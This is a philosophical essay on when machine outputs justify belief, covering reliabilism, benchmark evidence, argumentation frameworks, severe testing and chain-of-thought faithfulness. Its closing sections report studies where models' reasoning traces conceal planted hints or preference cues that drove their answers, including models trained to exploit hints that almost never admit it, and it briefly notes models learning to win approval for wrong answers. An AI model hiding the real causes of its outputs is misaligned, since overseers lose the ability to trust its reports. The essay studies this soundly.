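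Durán's definition of reliability also has a gap. He describes the indicators as conferring reliability, and some do, such as careful coding. But a validation study gives people evidence that a machine is accurate without making it more accurate. Suppose someone builds a machine carelessly and never tests it, and it happens to be very accurate. On Goldman's simple theory, its outputs justify belief. Durán's definition seems to exclude them because it also requires the indicators.

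### Three types of reliability indicator

Technical performance is the most familiar type of evidence of reliability. A hospital might compare a program's forecast of a disease's progression with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease. Past failures also count as evidence, and Durán cites the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had tested the software poorly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to catch software faults.

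Scientific practice covers how well the builders worked established knowledge into the system. In 2020 researchers used BenevolentAI, which searches biomedical data, to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The system links diseases, genes and drugs in a graph, and the graph showed that baricitinib inhibits a protein involved in the virus's entry into cells. Durán imagines a second system that suggests the same drug from patterns in data alone. He thinks researchers shouldn't believe the second system's suggestion until clinical trials support it.

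Social assessment is other people's evaluation of the output. After the baricitinib announcement, Favalli and colleagues warned that the drug could also weaken patients' defences against other viruses, which would be dangerous for those with poor immunity. The original team largely accepted this, and research on the drug continued.

Durán admits he has no rule for weighing the indicators when they conflict. He also accepts that a system can be reliable in one setting but not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched local doctors' judgement.

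### The face classifier

Durán's main test case is a program that sorted photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) describes and defends the study, which used ID photos of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of whom were convicted or wanted. The best of its four classifiers had an AUC of 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that the classifier was right about 95% of the time, but it means that a randomly chosen criminal's photo had a 95.4% chance of scoring as more "criminal" than a randomly chosen non-criminal's. The classifier's accuracy was 89.51%, compared with 61% for calling everyone a non-criminal.

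Wu and Zhang tested whether the classifier had memorised its training photos by retraining it with randomly assigned labels. Accuracy fell to 48%. This counts against memorisation, but a classifier that had learned to recognise where each photo came from would also fail on random labels.

Police forces had published or supplied all the criminals' photos, while Wu and Zhang collected the rest from the internet, mostly portraits that organisations such as law firms and estate agents had taken for their websites. Critics thought they saw a hint of a smile in the typical non-criminal faces. Wu and Zhang replied that their Chinese students and colleagues saw only a more relaxed look. Even that difference could be enough for a classifier to use. The researchers also conceded that they couldn't control for social class, and guessed that performance would drop if they did.

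Wu and Zhang cropped the photos to the face and added visual noise to hide traces of particular cameras, and the best classifier still scored 77%. This helps rule out the cameras as an explanation, but the classifier could still have relied on facial expressions.

In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) showed how easily such a result can arise. They trained a simple classifier to separate 1,721 police mugshots from 1,721 photos in a public collection of faces. It scored 95.86% on photos held back from training. They then tried it on 689 photos from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction, and it labelled 63% of them criminal. The experiment shows that a high score on held-back photos doesn't rule out the mistake, though it can't prove that Wu and Zhang's classifier made the same one, because it used different photos.

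Durán's own explanation is that the classifier's outputs, however accurate, justified nothing about criminality because the classifier had no connection to psychology, law or the social study of crime. A plain reliabilist has a simpler explanation, which is that the classifier was reliable at telling two collections of photos apart and nobody had shown that it was reliable at anything else.

One way to choose between these explanations is to imagine the classifier passing a much harder test. Bowyer and colleagues suggest using pairs of identical twins in which only one twin has a criminal record. If the classifier picked the right twin 90% of the time, and did so again with new twins in several countries, it would still have no connection to any accepted theory of crime. But it would be stubborn to keep disbelieving it, and criminologists would need to explain its success. Durán leaves some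 room for this, since he allows that pure data analysis can warrant belief once the relevant experts have assessed its outputs.

I think reliability decides whether the classifier's outputs deserve belief, and background knowledge helps people find out how reliable it is. That role is still large, because without some idea that expressions, cameras and social class might affect the outputs, nobody would know which new photos to test the classifier on.

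### Which process produced this answer?

Even if the classifier had worked as well as its test results suggested, it would usually have been wrong when it called someone a criminal. Wu and Zhang made this point themselves, using a detection rate of 89%, a false-alarm rate of 7% and a crime rate of 0.36%:

P(criminal | positive) = 0.89 × 0.0036 / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) = 4.39%

On the same figures, about 93% of the classifier's outputs would be true, because nearly everyone is a non-criminal and it would usually label non-criminals correctly. Durán's definition requires true outputs "most of the time". The classifier meets that requirement if we count all its outputs, but falls far short if we count only its "criminal" labels.

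This is a case of what philosophers call the generality problem. In Earl Conee and Richard Feldman's example, Smith looks out a window on a sunny afternoon and believes there is a maple tree outside. The process that produced his belief can be classified as perception, as vision, or as vision in good light. Each type has its own success rate, and it isn't obvious which rate determines whether Smith is justified.

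The problem is worse for general-purpose models, because one system answers questions about everything. Suppose a clinic has checked 10,000 answers from a model, and a nurse now asks it for a child's dose of a drug:

| Description of the process | Answers checked | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer from this model | 10,000 | 9,400 | 94% |
| Answers to medical questions | 1,000 | 880 | 88% |
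| Answers about drug doses | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| Answers about children's doses | 20 | 11 | 55% |

If justification requires 90% reliability, the nurse is justified only on the broadest description. Always choosing the narrowest description doesn't work either, because it covers only this one answer. Its reliability is then either 100% or 0%, and the nurse is justified exactly when the answer is true. Narrow groups are also harder to measure. With 11 right answers out of 20, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 34% to 74%.

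One reliabilist reply is to use whatever description ordinary people would choose. Martin Jönsson showed people clips from television crime dramas and asked how a character had come to believe something. For 12 of the 16 questions, more than half the participants used the same verb. But ordinary people would probably describe the nurse's case as "she asked the chatbot", which corresponds to the 94% row, the least helpful one.

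Jack Lyons instead defines the process by its algorithm plus the factors that affect its performance, which for vision include lighting and attention. For a language model, these factors might include the subject, the language of the question and whether the model can look things up. This seems the best of the replies for machines, although someone has to find out which factors matter.

Juan Comesaña points out that rival theories have the same trouble, since they all need an account of what a belief is based on. He may well be right, but the nurse still has to choose a group. She should use the narrowest one that differs in ways known to affect accuracy and contains enough checked answers to measure it. Here that is probably drug doses, at 75%, and the children's figure is a reason for extra caution, so she should look the dose up.

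The description also has to cover more than the model. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that what tracks the truth is an "arrangement" of a model and the records, tools, sensors and reviewers available for a particular task. For example, the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" deserves far more trust when it comes from a calibrated instrument with logs than when a model writes it because such numbers are common in laboratory reports. He predicts that each addition will help only with tasks that need it, so access to records should help when a record is missing. If that is right, a success rate measured with a search tool switched on is weak evidence of how the same model performs with it switched off.

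### The clairvoyance objection

Suppose a machine is highly reliable, but its user has no reason to think so. BonJour's Norman is a reliable clairvoyant who has no reason to think he is one, and his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour argued that Norman is irrational whether or not he believes he is clairvoyant. If he does, he has no grounds for that belief. If he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the President is, and he should treat his belief about the President as a hunch.

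Keith Lehrer's example of Truetemp is closer to the case of machines. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate beliefs about it. He believes that it is exactly 74.5 degrees, but he has no idea why he believes this and never checks.

Goldman replied that Norman has evidence against being clairvoyant. If he were clairvoyant, he would probably have noticed by now, because his strange beliefs would have kept turning out true. He has noticed no such pattern, and that defeats his justification. Beddor tests this reply with a clairvoyant baby who is too young to have noticed anything. He is inclined to think that the baby's belief is justified, which suggests that Norman's belief is unjustified because he lacks a track record.

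The reply relies on defeaters, which reliabilists have found hard to explain in their own terms. Goldman proposed that a belief is defeated if the person could have used another reliable process that would have led them to drop it. Beddor's counterexample is a museum visitor who sees a red sculpture. A staff member tells her it is really white and lit by red lamps, and then the curator tells her that the staff member is thinking of a different exhibit. The visitor should now believe again that the sculpture is red. But she could still have used the generally reliable process of believing the staff member, so on Goldman's account her belief remains defeated.

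Whatever the right theory of defeaters is, most people using an unfamiliar chatbot are like the adult Norman. They know that chatbots can be confidently wrong, and they have no track record for this one. They need some evidence that it is reliable, though they don't need to follow its reasoning. Comesaña adds a similar requirement to reliabilism, so that a justified belief must come from a reliable process and also be based on evidence the believer has. This concedes something to BonJour, but the requirement is easy to meet for machines, because a developer or hospital can test the machine and publish the results.

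Evidence that a machine is reliable has to come from outside the machine. In an example from Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne believes whatever her petrol gauge shows. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and she eventually concludes that the gauge is very accurate. She never checked the tank any other way, so she couldn't have caught the gauge being wrong. Someone who tests a chatbot by asking it whether its earlier answers were right does much the same thing.

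### Can reliability sustain shared knowledge?

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) accepts that reliable sources pass knowledge on, but argues that they can't sustain a society's knowledge by themselves. Engineers can use Pythagoras' theorem without knowing a proof because other people have understood one. Knowledge grows because people examine the grounds for it and correct them. Hila argues that language models only transmit information whose grounds people have already established. If everyone settles for reliable answers, fewer people will understand the grounds, and eventually nobody will be able to correct them.

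Models have now proved mathematical results that nobody had proved before, so the claim that they only transmit what people already know is out of date, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on that claim. A reliabilist can reply that not everyone has to understand everything. Hila agrees, and says people may rely on sources they can't follow if they keep assessing how reliable those sources are. A reliabilist can add that this assessment doesn't require understanding the machine, just as you can compare weather forecasts with the weather without knowing any meteorology.

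That works well for weather, because people can check a forecast the next day. It works less well where someone has to understand the subject to notice a mistake. Favalli and colleagues based their objection to baricitinib on how the drug acts on the body, and people who knew only BenevolentAI's success rate couldn't have made it. Durán counts this sort of criticism as an indicator of reliability, so his theory also needs some people who can give and assess reasons. Under Hila's argument, individual readers may rely on a machine they can't follow, but the argument is a good reason for a profession not to let all its members do so.

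### What a benchmark score shows

Most public evidence of a model's reliability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a method of scoring the answers. Suppose a model gets 900 out of 1,000 questions right. If the 1,000 questions were a random sample from a larger set, the model's success rate on that set is probably between 88% and 92%.

This margin covers only luck in drawing the sample, not differences between your questions and the benchmark's. If a model gets 98% of easy questions and 58% of hard ones right, it scores 90% on a benchmark where 80% of the questions are easy and the rest are hard. If 70% of your own questions are hard, you should expect it to get only 70% right. The accuracy of Bowyer and colleagues' classifier fell further, from 95.86% on its own test to about 37% on the third collection, assuming that nobody in that collection was a criminal.

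Even when the questions match, a score of 90% means a 90% chance that the next answer is right only if you know nothing else about it. If the question is unusually hard, or the answer contradicts a good textbook, the chance is lower.

Reliability can also change over time. Weather forecasts are better than they were 20 years ago, so an old success rate understates their current reliability. A language model's score can go out of date when the developer updates the model, or when the facts change and the model cannot look them up.

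Sometimes a benchmark stops being good evidence. SWE-bench Verified gives models real problems from software projects and runs automated tests on their solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Seeing the problems in training raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so it is impossible to tell from a score alone whether it is too high or too low.

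OpenAI's announcement was an undercutting defeater, meaning that it gave people reason to doubt the scores as evidence of programming ability, though the models could program as well as before. Anyone who had relied on those scores needed new evidence, ideally from problems the models hadn't seen and tests that someone had checked.

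## Withstanding examination

A success rate describes a group of answers, but someone who has to act on one answer can also look for something wrong with it. People judged claims this way long before benchmarks existed.

### The standard

An output withstands examination when each relevant challenge to it or its support has an adequate answer. A challenge can be a possible defeater, such as "this ignores the healthy people who test positive", or a request for grounds, such as "where did the 5% come from?" A challenge is relevant if it bears on whether the output is true or its support is sound. An answer is adequate if it removes the challenge, whether or not the challenger accepts it.

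The terse medical answer of 1.9% does well by this standard. If someone asks why it divides by 0.00099 + 0.04995, the sum can be explained as the share of all people who test positive. The same kind of questioning exposes the error in the polished answer of 99%, which is the share of ill people who test positive, not the share of people with positive tests who are ill.

The standard requires only that challenges to the output have adequate answers. The machine doesn't have to supply the answers, and nobody has to raise the challenges. The terse machine printed one line without explanation, but any numerate reader can explain the divisor. But people usually find out whether a challenge has an answer by raising it.

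### From Socrates to the burden of proof

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that people who can't give an account of something, to themselves and to others, don't fully understand it. In Paul Shorey's 1930 translation, someone who knows what is good must be able to defend their view of it as if in battle, "running the gauntlet of all tests". Shorey notes that it matters little whether the objections come from other people or from the thinker's own mind.

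Plato's *Meno* explains why it is worth having reasons even for a belief that is already true. A guide with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa will get travellers there as well as one who knows the way. But Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which in legend ran away unless someone tied them down, and he says that reasoning ties an opinion down. A patient who believes the 1.9% without knowing why may drop it on reading the polished answer. Following the count of 100,000 people would let that patient see what is wrong with the 99%.

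More recent philosophers have asked which challenges a believer has to meet. Annis (1978) argued in *A Contextualist Theory of Epistemic Justification* that this depends on the setting. He imagines Jones, who has no medical training and believes that a virus causes polio. Jones remembers a newspaper reporting that Salk, who developed a polio vaccine, said so. That is good enough in ordinary life, but a candidate for a medical degree would have to do much better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism*, Annis required people to meet only objections that express real doubts, and thought it mattered who raised the objections.

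Michael Williams's default and challenge model includes a similar idea. Cìntora (2011) quotes Williams's account at length and attacks it in *Brief commentary on Michael Williams’ Criticism of Agrippan Scepticism*. Williams rejects the view that people can responsibly hold a belief only if they can cite evidence for it. He compares that view to a legal system that presumes the accused guilty. On his model, people are entitled to a belief until someone offers a specific reason to think that it is false or that they formed it unreliably.

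Cìntora objects that moving the burden of proof onto the challenger doesn't show that the claim is true. He adds that a community of creationists could hold on to its beliefs by dismissing every challenge as unreasonable. He also borrows an example from Crispin Wright, in which you take part in a trial of a drug that inverts colour vision. Half the participants have taken the drug and half a placebo, and you don't know which you took. If a wall looks red to you, you have no more reason to think that you took the drug than that you didn't, but you still can't trust your eyes.

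Williams could fairly reply that the news about the trial is a specific reason for doubt. Cìntora then asks why having no evidence about your eyesight should be any better than having balanced evidence. A decent answer is that people have relied on their eyesight successfully all their lives. A machine that nobody has tested on this kind of question has no such history, so "why believe this?" is a relevant challenge to its output even from someone with no specific doubt. After a hospital has tested the machine and published a good record, a doubter needs a more specific reason.

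Leite, who holds that being justified in a belief is ordinarily a matter of being able to defend it, deals with the creationists more directly. He judges a defence by how well the reasons support the belief given how the world actually is, so a group can stubbornly reject a good defence or accept a bad one.

### Dung's admissible sets

Answers can face challenges of their own, and after a few rounds it becomes hard to keep track of who is ahead. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, worked out a formal way to do it, based on the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". He starts with a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which, and adds three definitions:

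- A set of arguments is **conflict-free** if no argument in it attacks any argument in it.
- An argument is **acceptable** with respect to a set if, whenever something attacks the argument, something in the set attacks the attacker.
- A set is **admissible** if it is conflict-free and every argument in it is acceptable with respect to that set.

An admissible set is therefore free of internal conflict and has a reply to every attack on its members. The medical answers, with one objection each to the polished and doubling answers, look like this:

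| Argument | Attacked by |
|---|---|
| Polished: the test detects 99% of ill people, so the chance of illness is 99% | Terse, Doubling, Mix-up |
| Terse: 99 of every 5,094 people who test positive are ill, so the chance is 1.9% | Polished |
| Doubling: the test misses 1% and has two outcomes, so the chance is 2% | Polished, Irrelevance |
| Mix-up: 99% is the share of ill people who test positive, which is a different quantity | Nothing |
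| Irrelevance: the number of outcomes has no bearing on the chance | Nothing |

Suppose a reader has only Polished and Terse to consider. They attack each other because their conclusions conflict. Each is admissible on its own, since it attacks its only attacker, so admissibility alone can't break the tie. Dung's example of such a tie is the "Nixon diamond", in which one argument concludes that Richard Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, and the other that he is against pacifism because he is a Republican.

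Dung also defines a more cautious choice, the grounded extension. For a finite list like this one, you find it by accepting every argument that nothing attacks, then adding every argument that the accepted ones defend, and repeating until there is nothing to add. In the tie between Polished and Terse, it includes neither.

Given all five arguments, the procedure first accepts Mix-up and Irrelevance. It then accepts Terse, because only Polished attacks Terse and Mix-up attacks Polished. The procedure stops there. It doesn't accept Polished because nothing attacks Mix-up. It doesn't accept Doubling either, although Doubling's conclusion is nearly right, because nothing attacks Irrelevance.

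The result can change when someone adds an argument. If the laboratory reports that its false-alarm rate was really 1%, the report attacks Terse, which is no longer accepted. If the report then turns out to be about a different test, Terse is accepted again.

Dung deliberately ignores the content of each argument. "That calculation is too short to be right" would count as an attack on Terse as much as the laboratory's report would, unless someone attacked it in turn. People still have to think of the attacks and judge which ones are good. A reader who never thinks of Mix-up cannot use this framework to choose between 99% and 1.9%.

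### When passing a check is evidence

All three medical answers would pass a check that the figure lies between 0% and 100%. Passing is almost no evidence that an answer is right, because nearly every wrong answer would pass too. A better check, which the doubling answer failed earlier, is to change the false-alarm rate and see whether the method still works.

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo makes this difference central to her account of evidence. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) sets out a severity requirement: data warrant a claim only if the claim agrees with the data and very probably would not have passed the test so well if it were false. The term "severity" comes from Karl Popper. Mayo adds that a sincere effort to find flaws isn't enough, because someone can try hard with a method that would have missed them.

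Mayo illustrates the requirement with an example from three of her critics. Someone sees a white swan and takes it as strong evidence that 90% of swans are white, because it refutes the rival claim that all swans are black. She points out that one white swan hardly rules out all the other possible percentages. Checking an answer against a single bad rival has the same weakness. Refuting the 99% in the medical example does little to show whether the right figure is 1.9% or 9%.

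### How much do repeated checks add?

Suppose an output has probability p of being right before it goes through n checks. Each check catches an error with probability q, independently of the others, and never rejects a right answer.

A right output is certain to pass all the checks. A wrong output gets past each one with probability 1 − q, so it gets past all n with probability (1 − q)^n. The probability that an output is right and passes is therefore p, and the probability that it is wrong and passes is (1 − p)(1 − q)^n. Bayes' rule divides the first by the sum of the two:

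P(right given all passed) = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n]

Suppose a machine is right 70% of the time, and its outputs go through three checks in turn. Each check passes every correct output and catches half of the errors that reach it. Out of 1,000 outputs, all 700 correct ones pass. Of the 300 wrong ones, 150 get past the first check, 75 past the second and about 38 past the third. An output that passes all three is correct with probability 700 / 737.5, or about 95%.

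The result depends heavily on whether the checks are independent. If they all miss the same errors, the 150 wrong outputs that pass the first check also pass the other two, and an output that passes all three has a 700 / 850, or about 82%, probability of being right. Asking the same model three times whether an answer is right could come close to this case.

Real checks probably fall in between. The middle column below assumes that 20% of wrong outputs contain an error that no check can catch, although each check still catches half of all errors.

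| Checks passed | Independent checks | 20% of errors invisible to every check | All blind spots shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 92% | 82% |

In the middle column, even a thousand checks would leave the probability at 92%. At that point it makes more sense to find a different kind of check than to add more of the same.

Real checks also reject some right answers. If each of three independent checks wrongly rejected 10% of right answers, an answer that passed all three would have a 93% chance of being right, but 27% of right answers would fail at least one. A check that rejects right and wrong answers equally often doesn't help tell them apart, however many it rejects.

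The formula also assumes that each output gets only one attempt. Suppose a machine always gets the same 70% of questions right and the other 30% wrong, and its operator keeps asking for new answers until one passes all three independent checks. Each new wrong answer has a one-in-eight chance of passing. Within 20 attempts, the operator will get a passing answer to about 93% of the questions the machine gets wrong. A passing answer is then right with probability 71%, almost the same as the 70% with no checks. Mayo calls this kind of problem a biasing selection effect. Anyone who reports that an answer passed three checks should also report how many earlier answers failed them.

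Mayo wouldn't put p into the assessment, because she uses severity to measure how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. On her definition, three independent checks of this kind would have a severity of 87.5%, whatever machine produced the output. But if the machine is right only 10% of the time, an output that passes has a 47% chance of being right, so it is still more likely wrong than right despite passing a fairly severe test. Mayo does allow prior probabilities in special cases where the quantity in question has its own frequency distribution. A machine's measured success rate is arguably such a case, and someone deciding whether to believe an output would be unwise to ignore it.

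### Do the challenges ever end?

If every answer can be challenged again, it may seem that no output could ever withstand examination. Zalabardo describes this problem, which goes back to the ancient sceptics Agrippa and Sextus Empiricus. An attempt to give evidence for a belief must go on for ever, go round in a circle or stop at an assumption without evidence.

In *Assertions Only*, Bronner (2013) describes an exchange in which Abe says it looks like rain tomorrow and Bea asks why she should think that's true. Abe says that the weatherman said so, then that he saw him say it on television, and each time Bea asks the same question. Bronner replies that Abe doesn't always have to answer with another statement. If you doubt that my watch is broken, I can show it to you, and it makes no sense to ask whether a watch is true. Bronner admits that you could still ask why the watch is relevant,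 and that showing you something else won't end such questions.

Michael Rescorla accepts that the questions could go on without end. In *Epistemic and dialectical regress*, he argues that this isn't worrying, because defending a claim in conversation is different from being justified in believing it.

Leite can't use that reply, because he ties the two together. He says instead that you must be able to defend each of your beliefs, but not all of them at once. In *A Localist Solution to the Regress of Epistemic Justification*, he adds that a defence can rest on claims if you correctly and responsibly believe there is no reason to doubt them. Perrine (2018), in *Justification, Justifying, and Leite's Localism*, finds a problem with this stopping point in one of Leite's own examples. A woman says that her sister is unhappy at work. There may be no reason to doubt this, but her spouse can still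 properly ask why she thinks so. Perrine seems right that questions don't have to stop just because there is no reason to doubt a claim.

Aikin explains the duty to answer objections in terms of defeaters. A bare "why?" about a well-supported claim isn't a defeater, because it asks for more support without showing that anything is wrong with the existing support. The regress shows that no examination can test everything at once, since every check takes something for granted. But an output that has survived 40 severe challenges is still better supported than one that failed the first, even if someone can think of another challenge.

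### The able debater

A skilled speaker may be able to defend a falsehood against anyone who questions it. In Plato's *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias claims that he would be more convincing than a doctor on questions of health. Socrates gets him to admit that this holds only in front of a crowd of people who don't know the subject, and not in front of doctors.

Siegel and Biro make a related complaint about pragma-dialectics, a theory that judges arguments by the rules of a well-run discussion. The participants choose their own starting points, so a conclusion can satisfy the theory and still be plainly unreasonable. The experiments with misled evaluators suggest that language models can also learn to win approval for wrong answers.

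The standard avoids this objection because it requires adequate answers, and a convincing answer may not be adequate. Leite draws the same distinction for people, noting that someone may be "silver-tongued but benighted". A brilliant advocate for the 99% might persuade every patient in a waiting room and still have no adequate answer to Mix-up.

The drawback of this reply is that an audience can no longer tell whether an output meets the standard by watching who seems to be winning. Gorgias's admission suggests a remedy, letting people who know the subject ask the questions. It also helps if they can redo a calculation or open a source themselves, because the speaker then has less control over what they see.

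### The expert who is right but can't argue

Some people are very good at a job but very bad at explaining how they do it. Robert Audi, whom Leite quotes, compares them to a child who has a good character but couldn't defend it against an attack. It would be odd to conclude that the child's character is bad.

Leite replies that a defence doesn't have to be eloquent. An inarticulate mechanic can justify the belief that your fuel pump is faulty by tapping it with a screwdriver and telling you to listen. The mechanic also only has to be able to give the defence under decent conditions, so failing to give it when tired or flustered doesn't count against the belief. These allowances cover many experts, but not those who can't point to anything that supports their belief.

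Leite accepts that very young children and animals can't justify their beliefs, and concludes that the words "justified" and "unjustified" don't apply to them in the ordinary way. He says we can still rely on a dog as we rely on an instrument, but that this is different from taking a person's word. A machine that gives answers without reasons seems closer to the dog than to the mechanic.

For machine outputs, the objection is easier to meet because other people can supply the answers. A pocket calculator can't defend its sums, but its users can point to its record and design. A good record is a general reason to believe an output, but it doesn't address every specific challenge. If a nurse says that a patient's blood sample came from a mislabelled tube, the machine's success rate on correctly labelled samples doesn't show that the result is right for that patient.

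Some true outputs will still fail examination because nobody has yet found the answer to a challenge. If nobody can say what supports an output, that is a reason to suspend judgement about it, but only a rebuttal that nobody can answer is a reason to think it false.

### The weak examiner

An output can also survive examination because the people examining it aren't able to find its errors. If each of three independent checks catches only 5% of errors, passing all three raises the probability that the output is right from 70% to 73%. Passing a single check that catches 90% of errors would raise it to 96%.

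This could easily happen with the medical example. In the British survey published by Valetopoulou and colleagues in 2024, most of the doctors and final-year students got a very similar question wrong, and the most common answer was 95%. A panel drawn from that group might well approve the polished answer unanimously. Their agreement would be weak evidence that the answer is right, because many of them would be making the same mistake.

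Severity handles this case correctly in principle, because an output gets little credit for passing a weak examination. The difficulty is finding out how weak an examination is. A hospital could plant known errors in a batch of outputs and count how many its examiners find, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

*Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* argues that, to apply Mayo's idea to an experiment, you have to know all the alternative hypotheses in advance. For a machine's output, that would mean listing every way it could be wrong, which nobody can do outside special cases such as machine-checked proof. An estimate of severity is therefore only as good as the list of errors behind it. If a hospital tests its examiners by planting only arithmetic mistakes, it doesn't learn how often they would notice an invented source.

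### Naming the examiner and the challenges

The standard also depends on which challenges count as relevant, and both extremes are useless. If every truth counts as a relevant challenge, no false output can pass, because its falsehood is an unanswerable challenge. The standard would then be at least as demanding as truth, and nobody could tell that an output met it without first knowing that the output was true. If only challenges that someone has raised count, an output that nobody questions passes automatically.

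"It withstood examination" is incomplete until someone adds who examined the output and what they looked for. In Annis's example, Jones passes in conversation but would fail in front of a medical board. With that information, the people relying on the output can see which challenges are still open and decide whether those matter to them.

A useful record for the terse answer might read: "A statistician redid the sum, tried the method with other false-alarm rates, and checked that it doesn't confuse the share of ill people who test positive with the share of positives who are ill. Nobody has checked where the 5% came from." That might be enough for a patient who wants to know whether a positive result makes illness likely, since even a false-alarm rate of 1% would raise the chance of illness only to 9%. A clinic planning to screen 100,000 people should ask the laboratory about the 5% first,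 because it would have to call back 4,995 healthy people at that rate but only 999 at 1%.

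## Stated reasons and the real causes of an output

A statistician can redo the sum in the terse answer without knowing anything about the machine. The sum is correct whether the machine calculated the 1.9% or copied it from somewhere and added the working afterwards.

Someone affected by a model's output may be unable to check whether the stated reason caused it. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the stated reason is high debts. The applicant can confirm that the debts are high, but not that they caused the rejection. If the cause was actually the applicant's postcode, paying off the debts won't get the loan approved.

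### Arguments and reports

Stated reasoning can do two jobs. As an argument, it offers grounds for the conclusion, and it is sound if its premises are true and support that conclusion. As a report, it describes what produced the output, and it is faithful if the description is correct. A text can do one job well and the other badly, as four versions of the medical example show:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
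|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | A program calculates 1.9% with Bayes' rule and prints the sum it used | A model copies 1.9% from an answer key in its prompt, then writes out the correct sum |
| **Unsound** | A program doubles the 1% miss rate and prints that as its method | A model answers 99% because the user suggested it, then writes the polished argument |

The copying model had a correct derivation available but didn't base its answer on it, much like the nurse who knew all the figures and still doubled the miss rate. But the belief that needs justifying is the reader's, and a reader who can follow the sum has good grounds for believing 1.9% in both cells of the top row.

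The doubling program's report does not support the 2% figure, but it shows anyone deciding whether to keep the program that its method will fail on other tests.

A good track record can be enough to trust an output without a faithful report, as with a pocket calculator. But the report has to be faithful when the reader trusts the output because of it. A doctor who thinks "I can't weigh these 200 measurements myself, but the program weighed the right ones" is relying on the program to have weighed them.

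In practice, a model's action can also succeed when its explanation is wrong, or fail when its explanation is right. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models tune two kinds of software and explain their choices. With compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, the models could observe little of what determined the speed. Their changes worked more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. With the settings of machine-learning runs, where they could observe much more, their explanations were right more often than their changes worked, by 30 points. The 61-point difference between these two results has a 95% interval from 33 to 91 and comes from only two domains, so its size is very uncertain. Chacón Sartori concludes that an explanation should be coherent, match the facts and be what the action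 was based on.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can't tell whether a trace is faithful just by reading it, so they change the question and see what happens. In the most common test, they ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to C, because the others give no evidence about faithfulness. They then count how many of the remaining traces mention the hint. If 40 of 100 answers switch and 10 of those 40 traces mention the hint, the acknowledgement rate is 25%.

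Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They planted answers suggested by supposed authorities, or arranged the worked examples so that the right answers followed a pattern. Both methods affected the models' answers, but the traces gave other reasons.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) extended the test to models trained to reason at length. Young reports that when hints influenced the answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged them only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Unfaithful traces were longer than faithful ones, so greater length did not indicate faithfulness. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

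Those two models are now old. Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave more out. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will often not learn that the model used the hint.

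These percentages also depend on the method used to classify traces. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A model's rate of 60% under one method could easily be 70% under another, so small differences between studies mean little.

### Mentioning a cue and acting on it

A reasoning trace can mention a hint without revealing that the hint decided the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) therefore counted only traces that stated an intention to tailor the answer. They gave 15 open-weight models cues about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, and then asked a question like whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees. The cues were either plain summaries or raw emails or browsing history, and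 they arrived either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool, as they might when a model works as an agent.

All 15 models stated the intention less often when the sign was indirect, and less often when it came through a tool than in a user message. The gap between the two sources ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close this gap. This matters because agents get much of their information through tools, and checking their actions directly takes a lot of resources.

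The study is less clear about how often the signs influenced the answers. Overall, between 43% and 58% of answers matched the planted preference. Each preference had two sides, planted equally often, so a model that ignored the signs but always took a side would match about half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases in which the model took a firm position without any sign, but some of the answers they count as silently following a preference may still have matched it by coincidence.

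### Testing without hints

As models improve, they fall for fewer planted hints, which leaves fewer cases to study. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). A model that ignores every hint passes the test without showing that it reports its reasons faithfully on ordinary questions.

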